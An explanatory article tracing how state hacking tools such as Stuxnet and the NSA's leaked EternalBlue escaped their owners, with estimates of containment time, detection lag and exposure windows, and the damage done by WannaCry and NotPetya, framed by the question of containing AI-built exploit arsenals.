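# Leaked state hacking tools and what they suggest about keeping AI-built arsenals contained

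## What a state hacking tool is and how it can leave its owner

A state hacking tool is software that an intelligence agency or a military uses to get into computers and phones without their owners' permission, mostly for spying and occasionally for sabotage. Agencies keep secret stockpiles of these tools and the software flaws they exploit, and several stockpiles have leaked. Since 2016, outsiders have published tools from two American agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and attackers have used some of them to do a great deal of damage. This history has become more relevant because AI models can now find flaws and write the code that exploits them, and states have begun to use them to do this. Governments' record of containing the older tools gives some indication of how well anyone will contain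 the new ones.

### A flaw in a lock

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make a program or device do what its owner did not permit. It is like a defect in a front-door lock, sold to a million homes, that lets someone open the door by pushing a specially bent card in beside the latch. An exploit is the means of using the flaw, like the bent card and the skill to use it. While the maker doesn't know about the flaw, both the vulnerability and the exploit are called zero-days.

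Once a software maker learns of a flaw, it can release a patch, but the patch protects only the computers on which someone has installed it. An attacker who got in before then may have left an implant, which is software that keeps access to a compromised machine and can continue to work after the flaw is patched. A full hacking tool usually has both an exploit to get in and an implant to stay.

If a state reports a zero-day flaw to the software's maker, the maker issues a patch, and the exploit stops working on every machine that installs it. If the state keeps the flaw secret, the exploit still works, but the state's own citizens, hospitals and banks use the same software and stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to report each flaw, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

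An exploit can still work after a patch is released, though. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict at ETH Zurich, distinguishes between exploits for flaws the maker doesn't know about, flaws it knows about but hasn't fixed, and flaws with a patch available. The first kind, called zero-days, are the most powerful because nobody has any warning. Yet Smeets notes that experienced agencies still rely mainly on known flaws, which suggests that many worthwhile targets are slow to update. Slow updates also keep a leaked tool dangerous long after the flaws it exploits become public.

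### Why a theft can go unseen

Thieves who steal software nearly always copy it and leave the original in place. Both versions work, so the owner has no reason to suspect anything. The owner can discover the theft only from some other trace, such as a log of who copied what, or from seeing the tool turn up in someone else's hands.

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an internal inquiry into the theft of the agency's own hacking tools, admits that the agency learned of the theft about a year later, and only because WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents, announced that it had the tools. If a rival state had taken the same files and kept them to itself, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It said the same was true of the vast majority of data on the systems the agency uses for its operations.

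### Five ways out

An insider can steal a tool with very little effort, because an employee or contractor who already has the password can copy the files and take them home. Locks and passwords do little to stop someone whose job requires access, so much depends on monitoring how that person uses it. The CIA task force found that the network it investigated did not monitor users' activity and had no robust audit of its servers.

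An outside intruder can steal tools from the network where the agency writes them, but the computers it uses to run operations are often easier to break into. An agency that doesn't want an operation traced back to it uses computers that look unconnected to it, which puts the tools on those computers outside its guarded buildings.

Targets can also capture a tool, because using it means delivering it to them. A target who records incoming traffic, or who finds an odd program on a server and keeps it, may have a copy good enough to study and rebuild. Every use carries some risk of this, so agencies ration their best tools. Smeets describes an NSA system called FOXACID, known from documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked, which automatically matched exploits to targets. It kept the most valuable exploits for the most important targets and used less valuable ones on technically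 skilled victims who were likely to notice.

A tool can also leave its owner when someone with access sells it. States buy exploits as well as write them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations essay, the CIA had bought four of the fourteen exploits it held at one time for Apple's iPhone software. A buyer can pay more for an exclusive exploit, but the broker may still quietly resell it, or the developer may have taken it to several brokers. Smeets thinks long-standing trading relationships reduce this risk without removing it. He adds that a buyer who suspects others hold the same exploit has a reason to use it quickly, before someone else's carelessness gets it patched, and that this hurry makes discovery more likely for everyone.

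Rediscovery, or collision, differs from the other routes because nobody takes anything. Another party examines the same product and finds the same flaw independently, so even a perfectly guarded stockpile can lose its secrets this way. Unlike a thief, the other party learns only of the flaw and does not get the tested code or implants that go with it. The owner may never find out. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, measured how often stockpiled flaws become public, but Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that this differs from how often a rival service finds one and keeps it secret.

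### Three measures of a loss

Three periods describe a tool's escape and its aftermath. Containment time runs from when the tool is made until someone its owner did not authorise first obtains it. Detection lag runs from then until the owner learns of the escape. The exposure window is the time during which the escaped tool still works on many machines, because no patch exists or people have not installed it.

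An invented case makes the counting easier to follow.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2018 | An agency finishes an exploit for a flaw in a common office router |
| 1 September 2019 | A contractor copies it to a private laptop and later sells it |
| 1 September 2020 | A security company describes break-ins at a bank, and the agency recognises its own code |
| 1 October 2020 | The router's maker, which the agency has now told, issues a patch |
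| 1 October 2022 | Few unpatched routers remain in use |

The containment time here is 18 months, from March 2018 to September 2019, and the detection lag is 12 months. The exposure window lasts 37 months, from the contractor's copying in September 2019 to October 2022, with 13 months before the patch and 24 after it. If the agency had noticed the copying the day it happened and told the maker immediately, the patch could have come out in October 2019, and with customers updating at the same pace the window would have been a year shorter. The other two years came from people not updating their routers, which the agency's vigilance would not have changed.

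Real cases are harder to measure. Agencies don't publish the date they finished a tool, so analysts often rely on the time stamp that programming software writes into the finished file, which will be wrong if the computer's clock was wrong. The date an exposure window closes is a matter of judgement, because there is no agreed number of vulnerable machines that counts as "many". The first clock barely applies to rediscovery, because the tool itself never leaves its owner.

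A worse problem is that the average detection lag across known cases is probably shorter than the true average, and no one can say by how much. A case can enter the public record only after somebody has noticed it, so every list is missing the thefts with the longest lags, those that a rival service carried out quietly and the owner still hasn't discovered.

### Stuxnet

The best-known early example of a state tool spreading beyond its owner's control is Stuxnet, which the antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported on 17 June 2010. Stuxnet was a worm, malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. It was designed to sabotage industrial equipment by reprogramming the small computers that control it. The United States and Israel had developed it for use against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, according to participants who spoke to the *New York Times*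 reporter David Sanger, whose account The Irish Times reprinted as *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*.

Stuxnet was the earliest known tool of its kind until SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) described a sabotage program whose core parts date from 2005. Symantec's *Fast16* found that the program's makers designed it to falsify simulations of high-explosive detonations, almost certainly to hinder nuclear weapons research. The program stayed obscure for two decades, whereas Stuxnet became public within about a year of its first known use, and security companies published their analyses of it.

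How Stuxnet got out is still somewhat disputed. Sanger's sources blamed a programming error. They said the worm got onto an engineer's computer inside the plant and began to spread around the world after the engineer went online. Sanger told Michigan Public (2012) that it "escaped like a zoo animal". Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, a technical study from February 2011, gives a different account. Each copy of the worm carried a record of the computers it had passed through, which let the analysts trace about 12,000 infections to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. They concluded that the worm had spread from there to the organisations' partners. They also found that it spread over local networks and on removable drives, which is hard to reconcile with a worm copying itself across the open internet.

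Symantec's evidence on the route is stronger because it comes from the worm itself, although the company had recovered only 3,280 samples and did not name the five organisations. An engineer's laptop could still have carried the worm for part of the route. In either version, the worm spread beyond its targets because of its design. Its makers wanted to reach computers with no internet connection, so they made it spread between machines by itself, and it infected other people's machines too. They had included some limits (a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after three infections), but by late September 2010 Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers. About 60 percent were in Iran, and the rest were spread across more than 150 countries.

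Applying the three measures to Stuxnet shows where they need care. On 22 June 2009, its makers compiled the earliest version that Symantec traced, and twelve hours later it reached a computer at one of the five organisations. If possession starts when the file arrives, containment lasted only those twelve hours. It seems more sensible to count possession from when somebody realises what they have, which puts containment at about a year, or longer if there were earlier versions. That realisation can come long after the file arrives. Someone uploaded part of fast16 to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files with many antivirus products, nearly ten years before SentinelLABS published its analysis, and hardly any of those products flagged it in that time.

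Stuxnet's detection lag was probably short because the security company that found the worm went public. Sanger reports that officials took the news to President Obama in the White House Situation Room. If an Iranian engineer had found the worm and kept quiet, the officials would have taken longer to find out.

The worm also relied on four unpatched flaws in Microsoft's software, and others had found at least two of them before Stuxnet used them. By Symantec's timeline, unrelated malware was using a flaw in Windows shortcut files in November 2008, some sixteen months before the first version of Stuxnet that did so. A security magazine published details of another, a printing flaw, in April 2009, and Microsoft did not patch it until September 2010. The timeline doesn't show whether Stuxnet's makers found these flaws themselves or picked them up from others, but either way other people could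 have used them.

Stuxnet's sabotage code was of little direct use against other targets, because industrial controllers differ from one site to the next. It did serve as a worked example, which Symantec guessed had taken five to ten core developers six months, with many others in support. The exploits for ordinary Windows computers were easier to reuse because they would work almost anywhere. Microsoft patched the shortcut flaw on 2 August 2010. Security Affairs reported that the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky still detected exploits for it 50 million times, on nearly 19 million machines, between November 2013 and June 2014. In 2016, by Kaspersky's count, almost a quarter of the users who encountered any exploit encountered one for this flaw.

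Those figures need some discounting. Kaspersky warned in *The 0 day vulnerability exploited by Stuxnet still threatens users* that it could not separate real attacks from harmless shortcut files left behind by one worm, which had generated them automatically. Later exploits for the flaw also don't all descend from Stuxnet, since criminals had found the flaw before Stuxnet appeared and anyone could read about it afterwards. The detections are better evidence of how many computers had gone without the patch. Kaspersky presumed that most of them came from servers that nobody was regularly updating, four years after the fix came out.

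## The Shadow Brokers and the NSA's tools, 2016 to April 2017

In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing dozens of working NSA tools, with some of the instructions. Stuxnet, by contrast, was a single tool that outsiders had to take apart before they could learn from it. The NSA tools came from Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the agency's hacking unit. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools.

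### Five releases in eight months

On 13 August 2016 a new Twitter account announced an auction of tools stolen from the "Equation Group", Kaspersky's name for TAO's hackers, according to *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reprinting a November 2017 New York Times investigation). The Shadow Brokers uploaded two archives, a free sample and an encrypted file that was for sale. Adam Caudill, who kept a searchable copy of everything the group released, described the encrypted file as containing exploits and implants for Linux and similar systems. The group wanted 1 million bitcoin, then worth about $576 million according to Symantec's *Equation* (2016), but the auction failed.

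The sample alone contained exploits for firewalls made by Cisco, Juniper, Fortinet and the Chinese company Topsec. Firewalls stand between an organisation's network and the internet. Fortune (2016) reported that the newest files appeared to date from 2013. Researchers who tried the tools found that they worked. *Alleged NSA Data Dump Contains Hacking Tools Rarely Seen* (Kan, 2016) described malware that stays in a device's built-in software even if the owner reinstalls the operating system.

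Cisco found that it had patched several of the flaws years before but had not known about one of them (Schneier, 2016, *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak*). The NSA's exploit for that flaw, EXTRABACON, attacked the software on Cisco's ASA firewalls by sending them a doctored network-management message. The exploit was at least three years old when it became public, but the flaw was still a zero-day. eWeek's *Cisco, Fortinet Warn of Shadow Brokers' Zero-Day Flaw Risks* reported that every version of the software was affected. The leaked code needed some work to run on newer versions, which outsiders soon did, according to De Tomas Colatin's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*.

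Some people at first doubted that the files were real. Their code names matched programs in Edward Snowden's leaked documents, but Symantec pointed out that those names were already public, so a forger could have copied them. Kaspersky's *Rare implementation of RC5/RC6 in 'ShadowBrokers' dump connects them to Equation malware* gave better evidence from the code, identifying more than 300 files with an unusual version of an encryption method that its analysts had seen only in Equation Group malware. Journalists then found a match in previously unpublished Snowden documents, which Schneier took as proof.

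The next releases were less impressive. On 31 October the group posted a "trick or treat" file whose contents were about ten years old, and Fortune (2016) reported that some experts saw it as an attempt to revive interest in the auction. In January 2017 the group published a price list of Windows tools, then a supposed farewell message with files that Kaspersky's antivirus software already detected. On 8 April it published a long complaint to President Trump that included the password to the archive it had failed to sell. Caudill thought much of the content was rather old and of little interest.

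Six days later, on Good Friday, it released the Windows tools.

### What the April release contained

The Norwegian security company mnemonic (2017) catalogued the three parts of the 14 April 2017 release as they came to light. The Windows archive was the most important. Another part held a kit for building and controlling malware. The third contained NSA operators' notes, including passwords and system layouts, on break-ins at companies that connect banks to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions.

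The Windows tools covered most of the steps of a break-in. An operator used a program called FuzzBunch to choose an exploit and run it against a target machine. FuzzBunch resembled Metasploit, a free toolkit that security testers use, and came with 13 exploits. Two of them, EternalBlue and EternalRomance, let an intruder in through the Windows file-sharing service. The implant, DoublePulsar, sat in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, and carried out commands sent in specially formed messages. Another program, DanderSpritz, let the operator collect data from the machine, clean its logs and change file timestamps.

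mnemonic's analysts thought the documentation and the tools for hiding might do more lasting harm than the exploits. Much of it was technique that skilled intruders already knew. What was new was having it all in one download, with a manual.

EternalBlue was the most dangerous of the exploits because it used a flaw in Server Message Block (SMB), the service Windows computers use to share files and printers. The service mishandled certain incoming messages, so an attacker could send one that made the computer run the attacker's own code. AusCERT's *ESB-2017.0661* (2017), an Australian notice about the patch, classed the effect as running arbitrary commands remotely and without authentication. The attacker needed no password, and nobody using the target computer had to open an attachment or click on anything.

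That very nearly describes a worm, since each machine it takes over can send the same messages to the next. Four days after the release, the security company Below0Day scanned the internet and counted 5.5 million machines with the file-sharing port open to anyone (*DoublePulsar Global Implants*, 2017). Many of those would have had the patch, but an attacker would lose nothing by trying them all.

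### Five years of use

NSA analysts spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing code to exploit it, three former operators told the New York Times for a May 2019 report that the NZ Herald carried. Early on they called the exploit EternalBluescreen because it so often crashed the computers it attacked, which risked alerting the target. It later became reliable, and the agency used it in a great many intelligence and counterterrorism operations. The NSA kept the flaw to itself for more than five years, according to the same report.

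People inside the NSA knew how powerful the Windows exploit was. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) quotes a Washington Post account in which officials compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". Former employees told the Post that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, while others regarded disclosure as disarmament. International Business Times UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* repeats one former official's worry that a target might notice the exploit and turn it on the United States, leaving the entire Defense Department vulnerable.

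The New York Times' sources said instead that the agency never seriously considered alerting Microsoft. The two accounts could both be true if worried officials talked among themselves but the agency never came close to deciding the question. Both come from anonymous former employees, and the NSA declined to comment on the later one. It's safer to conclude that some people saw the danger than that the agency formally weighed it.

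### The warning to Microsoft

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft issued MS17-010, a bulletin with patches for six serious flaws in the file-sharing service. A month earlier it had called off its February updates at the last minute, with little explanation. Microsoft usually credits whoever reported a flaw, but Threatpost noticed that it had credited no one for these.

When the Shadow Brokers published the Windows tools on 14 April, researchers found that EternalBlue worked on their test computers, and for some hours they believed they were looking at live zero-days. Roberts (2017), in *Microsoft Says It Has Patched Leaked NSA Hacks*, quoted a well-known security account's explanation that the test machines didn't have the March updates. That night Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) listed nine of the leaked exploits as already patched. MS17-010 had dealt with four, including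 EternalBlue and EternalRomance, and older updates had dealt with the other five, one of them in 2008. Three more worked only on versions of Windows and other products that Microsoft no longer supported.

All of that is documented, but the claim that the NSA tipped off Microsoft rests on press reports. According to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*, the Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency went to Microsoft after learning that the Shadow Brokers had stolen the tool. The New York Times gave the same account two years later. Microsoft's own statement at the time seems to contradict this. It told The Intercept, in a passage that emptywheel (2017) reproduces, that apart from reporters nobody had contacted it "in relation to the materials released by Shadow Brokers". But that statement would still be true if the NSA had reported some flaws in February without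 mentioning any theft.

Threatpost reviewed the other explanations in circulation. Microsoft might have bought the flaws from a middleman or the Shadow Brokers, or it might have worked from the January price list, which named EternalRomance and EternalSynergy. Jake Williams, a former TAO operator, had argued at the time that the asking price suggested a zero-day in the file-sharing service. Microsoft's engineers could have used such a hint to decide where to look, but they would still have had to find the flaws themselves. The NSA explanation is the most likely, since two newspapers with sources in the agency reported it and it accounts for the missing credit.

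The date of the warning is much less certain. The New York Times put it one month before the 2017 releases, which is about when the patch came out. Microsoft is unlikely to have written and tested fixes for every supported version of Windows in a few days, so the warning probably came earlier. A later report in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette gives a more plausible order, in which the NSA learned that others had the tool and alerted Microsoft, Microsoft issued the patch, and the group published the tool about a month later. The postponed February updates would fit a warning in January or early February, but no one has confirmed a connection.

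The agency might have acted sooner. emptywheel calculated that it had at least 96 days between the January price list and the April release. The patch appeared 65 days into that period, seven months after the first post in August 2016. The NSA knew from August that somebody had a large collection of TAO tools, though it may not have known that EternalBlue was among them.

The timing was also lucky. Users had a month's head start because the Shadow Brokers happened to wait before publishing the tools. Techdirt asked what would have happened if they had published in 2014, or at any other time when Microsoft had no patch ready.

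### Where the tools came from

Two questions tend to get run together here. One is how the files left the NSA, and the other is who published them.

Some of the evidence points to an insider. The New York Times investigation found that the group had three complete TAO tool kits, as if somebody had carried them out on a thumb drive. The group also knew things that weren't in the files. When Williams wrote about the leaks on his company's blog, the group named him as a former TAO hacker, which he had never disclosed, and gave details of operations he had worked on.

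For a while, Harold Martin looked like that insider. He was a contractor who had been taking classified material home since the late 1990s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. He kept it in his house, shed and car, and it included much of what the Shadow Brokers had. Half an hour before the group announced its auction, a Twitter account tied to Martin sent two Kaspersky researchers cryptic messages, including one that mentioned a "shelf life" of three weeks. The researchers alerted the NSA, according to Axios' *Kaspersky Lab helped nab alleged classified data thief* (2019).

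Yet investigators came to believe that Martin had not deliberately supplied the group. He pleaded guilty to keeping the material and received a nine-year prison sentence in July 2019, but officials never found proof that he had shared it with anyone, as Reuters reported in *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019). They also looked into whether someone had stolen the files from him, which would explain the overlap, but no public evidence supports that theory.

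The other case is Nghia Pho, a TAO developer who kept top secret material at his Maryland home from 2010 until March 2015. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison* reports that he was sentenced to 66 months and that a prosecutor said the NSA had to abandon important initiatives because of him. The department did not connect him to the Shadow Brokers, but he fits the New York Times's description of an unnamed TAO developer who took hacking tools home and lost them to Russian hackers.

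Kaspersky's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* describes a computer like his. In September 2014 the company's antivirus software flagged NSA tools on a machine in the Baltimore area and sent an archive of them back to its analysts. The archive contained source code and four documents with classification markings. Kaspersky said its chief executive had the archive deleted. It also said that on 4 October the owner had installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office containing a backdoor, apparently after switching the antivirus off. Unknown intruders could therefore have taken the tools.

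Kaspersky was defending itself when it published this account, since American officials suspected that Russian spies had used its software to find the files. Even if the account is right, its link to the Shadow Brokers isn't very direct. Caudill noticed that the group never released any source code, although this machine contained some. None of the leaked files date from after 2013, but Pho kept taking material home until 2015.

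Caudill thought the files more likely came from a staging server, an outside computer that the agency runs operations from. Operators would copy finished tools and notes there but have no reason to add source code or training material, which were missing from the releases. Another intelligence service could have captured the server. De Tomas Colatin cites a September 2016 Reuters report with a similar explanation, that an NSA employee had used the tools and left them exposed on a remote computer. This explains the August sample better than the later releases, which included PowerPoint presentations and other files that operators don't use in hacking. The New York Times' reporters thought those files made an exposed server unlikely to be the only source, and that some of the files seemed to come from different times.

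American officials strongly believed that Russia published the files. They pointed to the way the group spread its releases over many months, much as Russian hackers had done with stolen Democratic Party emails in 2016. Russia also had a motive, since American security companies had spent two years exposing its operations. Officials have not made public any evidence firmer than this pattern and motive. A Russian service could have obtained the files by any of the routes above, so Russian involvement wouldn't rule out either an insider or a server.

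None of these theories is established. Fifteen months into the investigation, officials still didn't know whether they were dealing with a hack, a leak or both, and a former TAO employee said the agency didn't know how to stop it. The NSA had suspended staff, given them polygraph tests and begun replacing much of its arsenal.

### Counting DoublePulsar

On 16 April, two days after the release of the April tools, mnemonic saw criminals using the exploits to distribute ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. SC Media's *DoublePulsar malware spreading rapidly in the wild following Shadow Brokers dump* reported that members of criminal forums were sharing the tools along with tutorials, some of them taken from security researchers.

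Researchers could measure this because the implant, DoublePulsar, changes how a Windows machine refuses a particular file-sharing request. The refusal includes a number, which is 65 on a clean machine and 81 on one with the implant installed. Anyone could send the request to every reachable address on the internet and count the machines that returned 81, and several people did.

| Date in April 2017 | Who scanned | Machines with DoublePulsar |
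|---|---|---|
| 18 April | Below0Day | 30,626 |
| 20 April | Dan Tentler, Phobos Group | 15,196 |
| 21 April | Below0Day | 56,586 |
| 21 April | BinaryEdge | 106,410 |
| 23 April | Dan Tentler, Phobos Group | about 143,000 |
| 24 April | BinaryEdge | 183,107 |

Tentler's first figure was so low because it came from a preliminary scan. The Register (2017) published it alongside a count of about 41,000 by the researcher Robert Graham. Other gaps are harder to explain. On 21 April BinaryEdge found almost twice as many infected machines as Below0Day. Four-fifths of the infections in Tentler's preliminary scan were in the United States, compared with about a third in BinaryEdge's and a quarter in Below0Day's, so the scans can't all have covered the same set of machines. Microsoft said it doubted the accuracy of the reports but didn't offer a number of its own.

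The growth is better supported than the totals, because it appears when the same people repeat the same scan. Below0Day's count rose by 85 percent in three days and BinaryEdge's by 72 percent. mnemonic relayed a figure of more than 200,000 on 25 April. A later version of Below0Day's page gives 344,000 for the following day but attributes it only to independent researchers, so it deserves less weight. All of these counts include only machines that respond to scans from the internet, so they would miss an infected computer behind an office firewall.

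Microsoft's patch had been out for five weeks when the first of these scans began.

### The three measures for EternalBlue

The time the exploit stayed contained can only be estimated within a range. If the NSA held the flaw for more than five years before the warning, it had the flaw by early 2012. Someone outside had the exploit by 14 April 2017 at the latest, and probably by the January price list, so the NSA may have kept it contained for about five years. It may also have done so for only one or two years, because the newest leaked files are from 2013, which suggests that somebody copied them then or soon afterwards, although a thief could have taken an old copy later. The Shadow Brokers may not have been the first outsiders to have the exploit, since researchers found in 2019 and 2021 that some NSA tools had been in Chinese hands before the group appeared.

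The detection lag is also known only to within a wide range. The NSA knew by 13 August 2016 at the latest that it had lost TAO tools, and it knew that EternalBlue was among them by the time it warned Microsoft, sometime before 14 March 2017. The lag was around three years if the tools were copied in 2013, but it could have been only weeks if they were copied shortly before the group went public.

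The start of the exposure window is uncertain for the same reason. There was no patch until March 2017, so whoever had the exploit could use it on almost any Windows machine they could reach, possibly for years. The window was still open in May 2019, 25 months after publication, when the New York Times reported that hundreds of thousands of computers remained unprotected. Its main example was a ransomware attack on the city of Baltimore. *No 'Eternal Blue' Exploit Found in Baltimore City Ransomware* (Krebs, 2019) soon disputed that example, reporting that the ransomware contained no trace of the exploit. But security companies were finding EternalBlue in other attacks almost every day, and one analyst at Palo Alto Networks expected attackers to go on using it "almost forever".

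## WannaCry and NotPetya, May and June 2017

Two worldwide attacks in 2017 used EternalBlue, the NSA exploit for Windows file sharing that the Shadow Brokers had published in April. WannaCry began on 12 May, 28 days after the publication and 59 days after Microsoft's patch. NotPetya began on 27 June, 74 days after the publication and 105 days after the patch. Western governments hold North Korea responsible for WannaCry and Russian military intelligence responsible for NotPetya. Both attacks did a great deal of damage, but WannaCry depended much more on the leaked exploit.

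### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware that demanded payment in bitcoin and spread as a worm, searching for more computers to infect. According to an FBI affidavit published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the worm identified the addresses on the local network and tried them one by one. It also generated internet addresses at random, and when a connection succeeded, it tried neighbouring addresses, which might belong to the same organisation. It copied itself to any computer it found with the flaw, and that copy started searching too.

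A Department of Homeland Security official told a White House briefing in December 2017 that American officials first heard of WannaCry from partners in the Asia-Pacific region. WannaCry spread through Europe within hours and eventually reached hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries.

A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped it that same evening by registering a web domain. Each copy of the worm first tried to reach a long domain name written into its code, and encrypted files only if it got no response. Nobody had owned the domain, but once Hutchins registered it, new copies got a response and shut down without encrypting anything. Registering the domain didn't recover files that were already encrypted or fix the flaw. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, admitted at the briefing that luck had played a part and said that "next time, we're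 not going to get so lucky."

Paying the ransom rarely helped. According to the FBI, the attackers had no automatic way to match a payment to the key for a victim's files, and the few people who reportedly got their files back had to contact the attackers and prove they had paid. Bossert took this as a sign that the attackers wanted havoc and that the money was a side benefit, though hasty work would explain it about as well.

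### Hospitals in England

The best measurements of WannaCry's effects on its victims come from the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, found that the worm disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and related services. At 34 of them, it locked staff out of their computers. The other 46 reported no infection but were still disrupted, for example because they had shut down their email as a precaution or shared records with an infected trust. The worm also infected 603 smaller organisations, nearly all of them family doctors' practices.

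NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments, not including repeat outpatient visits. It estimated the full total at 19,494, using the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments. At least 139 patients with a possible cancer had an urgent appointment cancelled. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. Staff wrote notes on paper and passed messages over WhatsApp because many trusts had no working email.

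No NHS organisation paid the ransom or reported harm to a patient. The lack of reported harm is weaker evidence than it sounds, because trusts were relied on to report any harm themselves and nobody counted the diverted ambulances. When the auditors reported in October 2017, the NHS had not calculated the cost of the attack.

Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the midlands and the east. NHS England believed the worm had reached these trusts earlier in the day, before Hutchins registered the domain, and did not think their security was worse than elsewhere. If timing explains the difference, many hospitals in the rest of the country would have been infected had he registered it a few hours later.

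### The case against North Korea

The United States publicly blamed North Korea in December 2017. Bossert said that Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had seen the American analysis and agreed. The following September, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer, in *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. Prosecutors say he worked for a North Korean front company and belonged to the hacking team that security companies call the Lazarus Group. They also accuse the team of the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. In a later indictment, the department named two more men and alleged that all three belonged to North Korean military intelligence. No court has tested these accusations.

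Much of the FBI's evidence concerns two earlier versions of WannaCry, which hardly anyone noticed. The first appeared in February 2017 and the second in March and April. All three versions share most of their code, and the FBI found no sign that anybody had published the source code of the first two. It concluded that the same people probably wrote all three. The February version also contained a table of data identical to one in the Lazarus Group's other malware. Someone using a North Korean internet address had also been reading a blog where a researcher at the security company RiskSense explained how EternalBlue worked.

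emptywheel's *In media res* objects that the FBI's timeline leaves out the Shadow Brokers' price list of January 2017. Visits from the same North Korean address to Microsoft's technical website began on 23 March, three weeks before the exploit became public. emptywheel finds this suspicious and thinks that, with the price list added, other culprits become far more likely. But the FBI admits that it doesn't know which of Microsoft's pages the person opened, and plenty of people read that site for ordinary reasons. The objection also does little to weaken the evidence from the shared code, which is the stronger part of the case.

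### NotPetya

NotPetya started in Ukraine, through an accounting program called M.E.Doc. The attackers had broken into the program's update system and used it to send malware to customers. Microsoft (2017) and the Ukrainian police both identified the updater as a source of infection. This step didn't require an NSA exploit. Customers' computers were set up to accept updates from the supplier, so even a fully patched machine would have run the file.

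Once inside a network, NotPetya collected passwords from the computer's memory and took over open sessions. It then used ordinary Windows administration tools to copy itself to other machines and run there. It also carried two of the leaked exploits, EternalBlue and EternalRomance. In a technical analysis published in October, Microsoft (2017) found that NotPetya tried these exploits on a target only when the other methods had failed.

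Craig Williams of Talos, Cisco's security research group, called NotPetya the fastest-spreading malware his team had seen. "By the second you saw it, your data center was already gone," he told Wired, in a remark reprinted by InsideHook. Early on, Microsoft saw it on more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine and then in 64 other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations (2018) later put the worldwide total at about 200,000 computers. Like WannaCry, NotPetya demanded a ransom, but it left the data useless.

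The Danish shipping company Maersk was among the worst hit. WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) is the fullest account. As Smarter MSP retells it, Maersk recovered only because a power cut had taken one backup in Ghana offline before the attack. In Pennsylvania, the Heritage Valley hospital group lost its heart care, radiology and surgery systems for about a week, and its administrative computers for almost a month.

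In February 2018 the British government blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and the White House did the same within hours. DW quotes a junior Foreign Office minister calling this the judgement of the UK government. Russia denied responsibility. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), four of the six wrote parts of NotPetya. Like Park, the officers have been charged but not tried.

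### What the attacks cost

Losses at individual companies are easier to establish than worldwide totals. The White House said only that NotPetya caused "billions of dollars" in damage, without giving a breakdown. More exact totals appear in press reports such as The Next Web's *US blames North Korea for global WannaCry cyberattack* (2017) and CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*, but neither outlet explained how they were calculated. For Maersk, Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) gives the same figure as the Council on Foreign Relations.

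| Attack | Victims covered | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Worldwide | Hundreds of millions of dollars, "if not billions" | U.S. Department of Justice |
| WannaCry | Worldwide | About $4 billion | The Next Web |
| NotPetya | Maersk | About $300 million | Axios |
| NotPetya | Heritage Valley, the FedEx subsidiary TNT Express and a large American drug maker | Nearly $1 billion together | U.S. Department of Justice |
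| NotPetya | Worldwide | "Billions of dollars" | White House |
| NotPetya | Worldwide | Up to $10 billion | CyberScoop |

Prosecutors did not name the drug maker, but Merck was the large American one that NotPetya hit. The prosecutors' figure combines its losses with those of the other two victims. Axios also cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80 percent of NotPetya's damage was in Ukraine. The losses of Western companies, which are the best documented, may therefore be a small part of the total.

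### Why so many machines were still open

Computers with Microsoft's March update were safe from EternalBlue. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the free patch had been available for two months. Windows XP got much of the attention because Microsoft no longer supported it and had issued no public patch for it, but it ran on only about 5 percent of the NHS's machines.

On 17 March and again on 28 April, the NHS's technology agency had asked trusts to install that patch. It couldn't order them to, and the health department had no formal way to find out whether they had done so. The agency had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. By the Sunday evening, two days after the worm struck, only 44 percent of family doctors' practices had the patches they needed.

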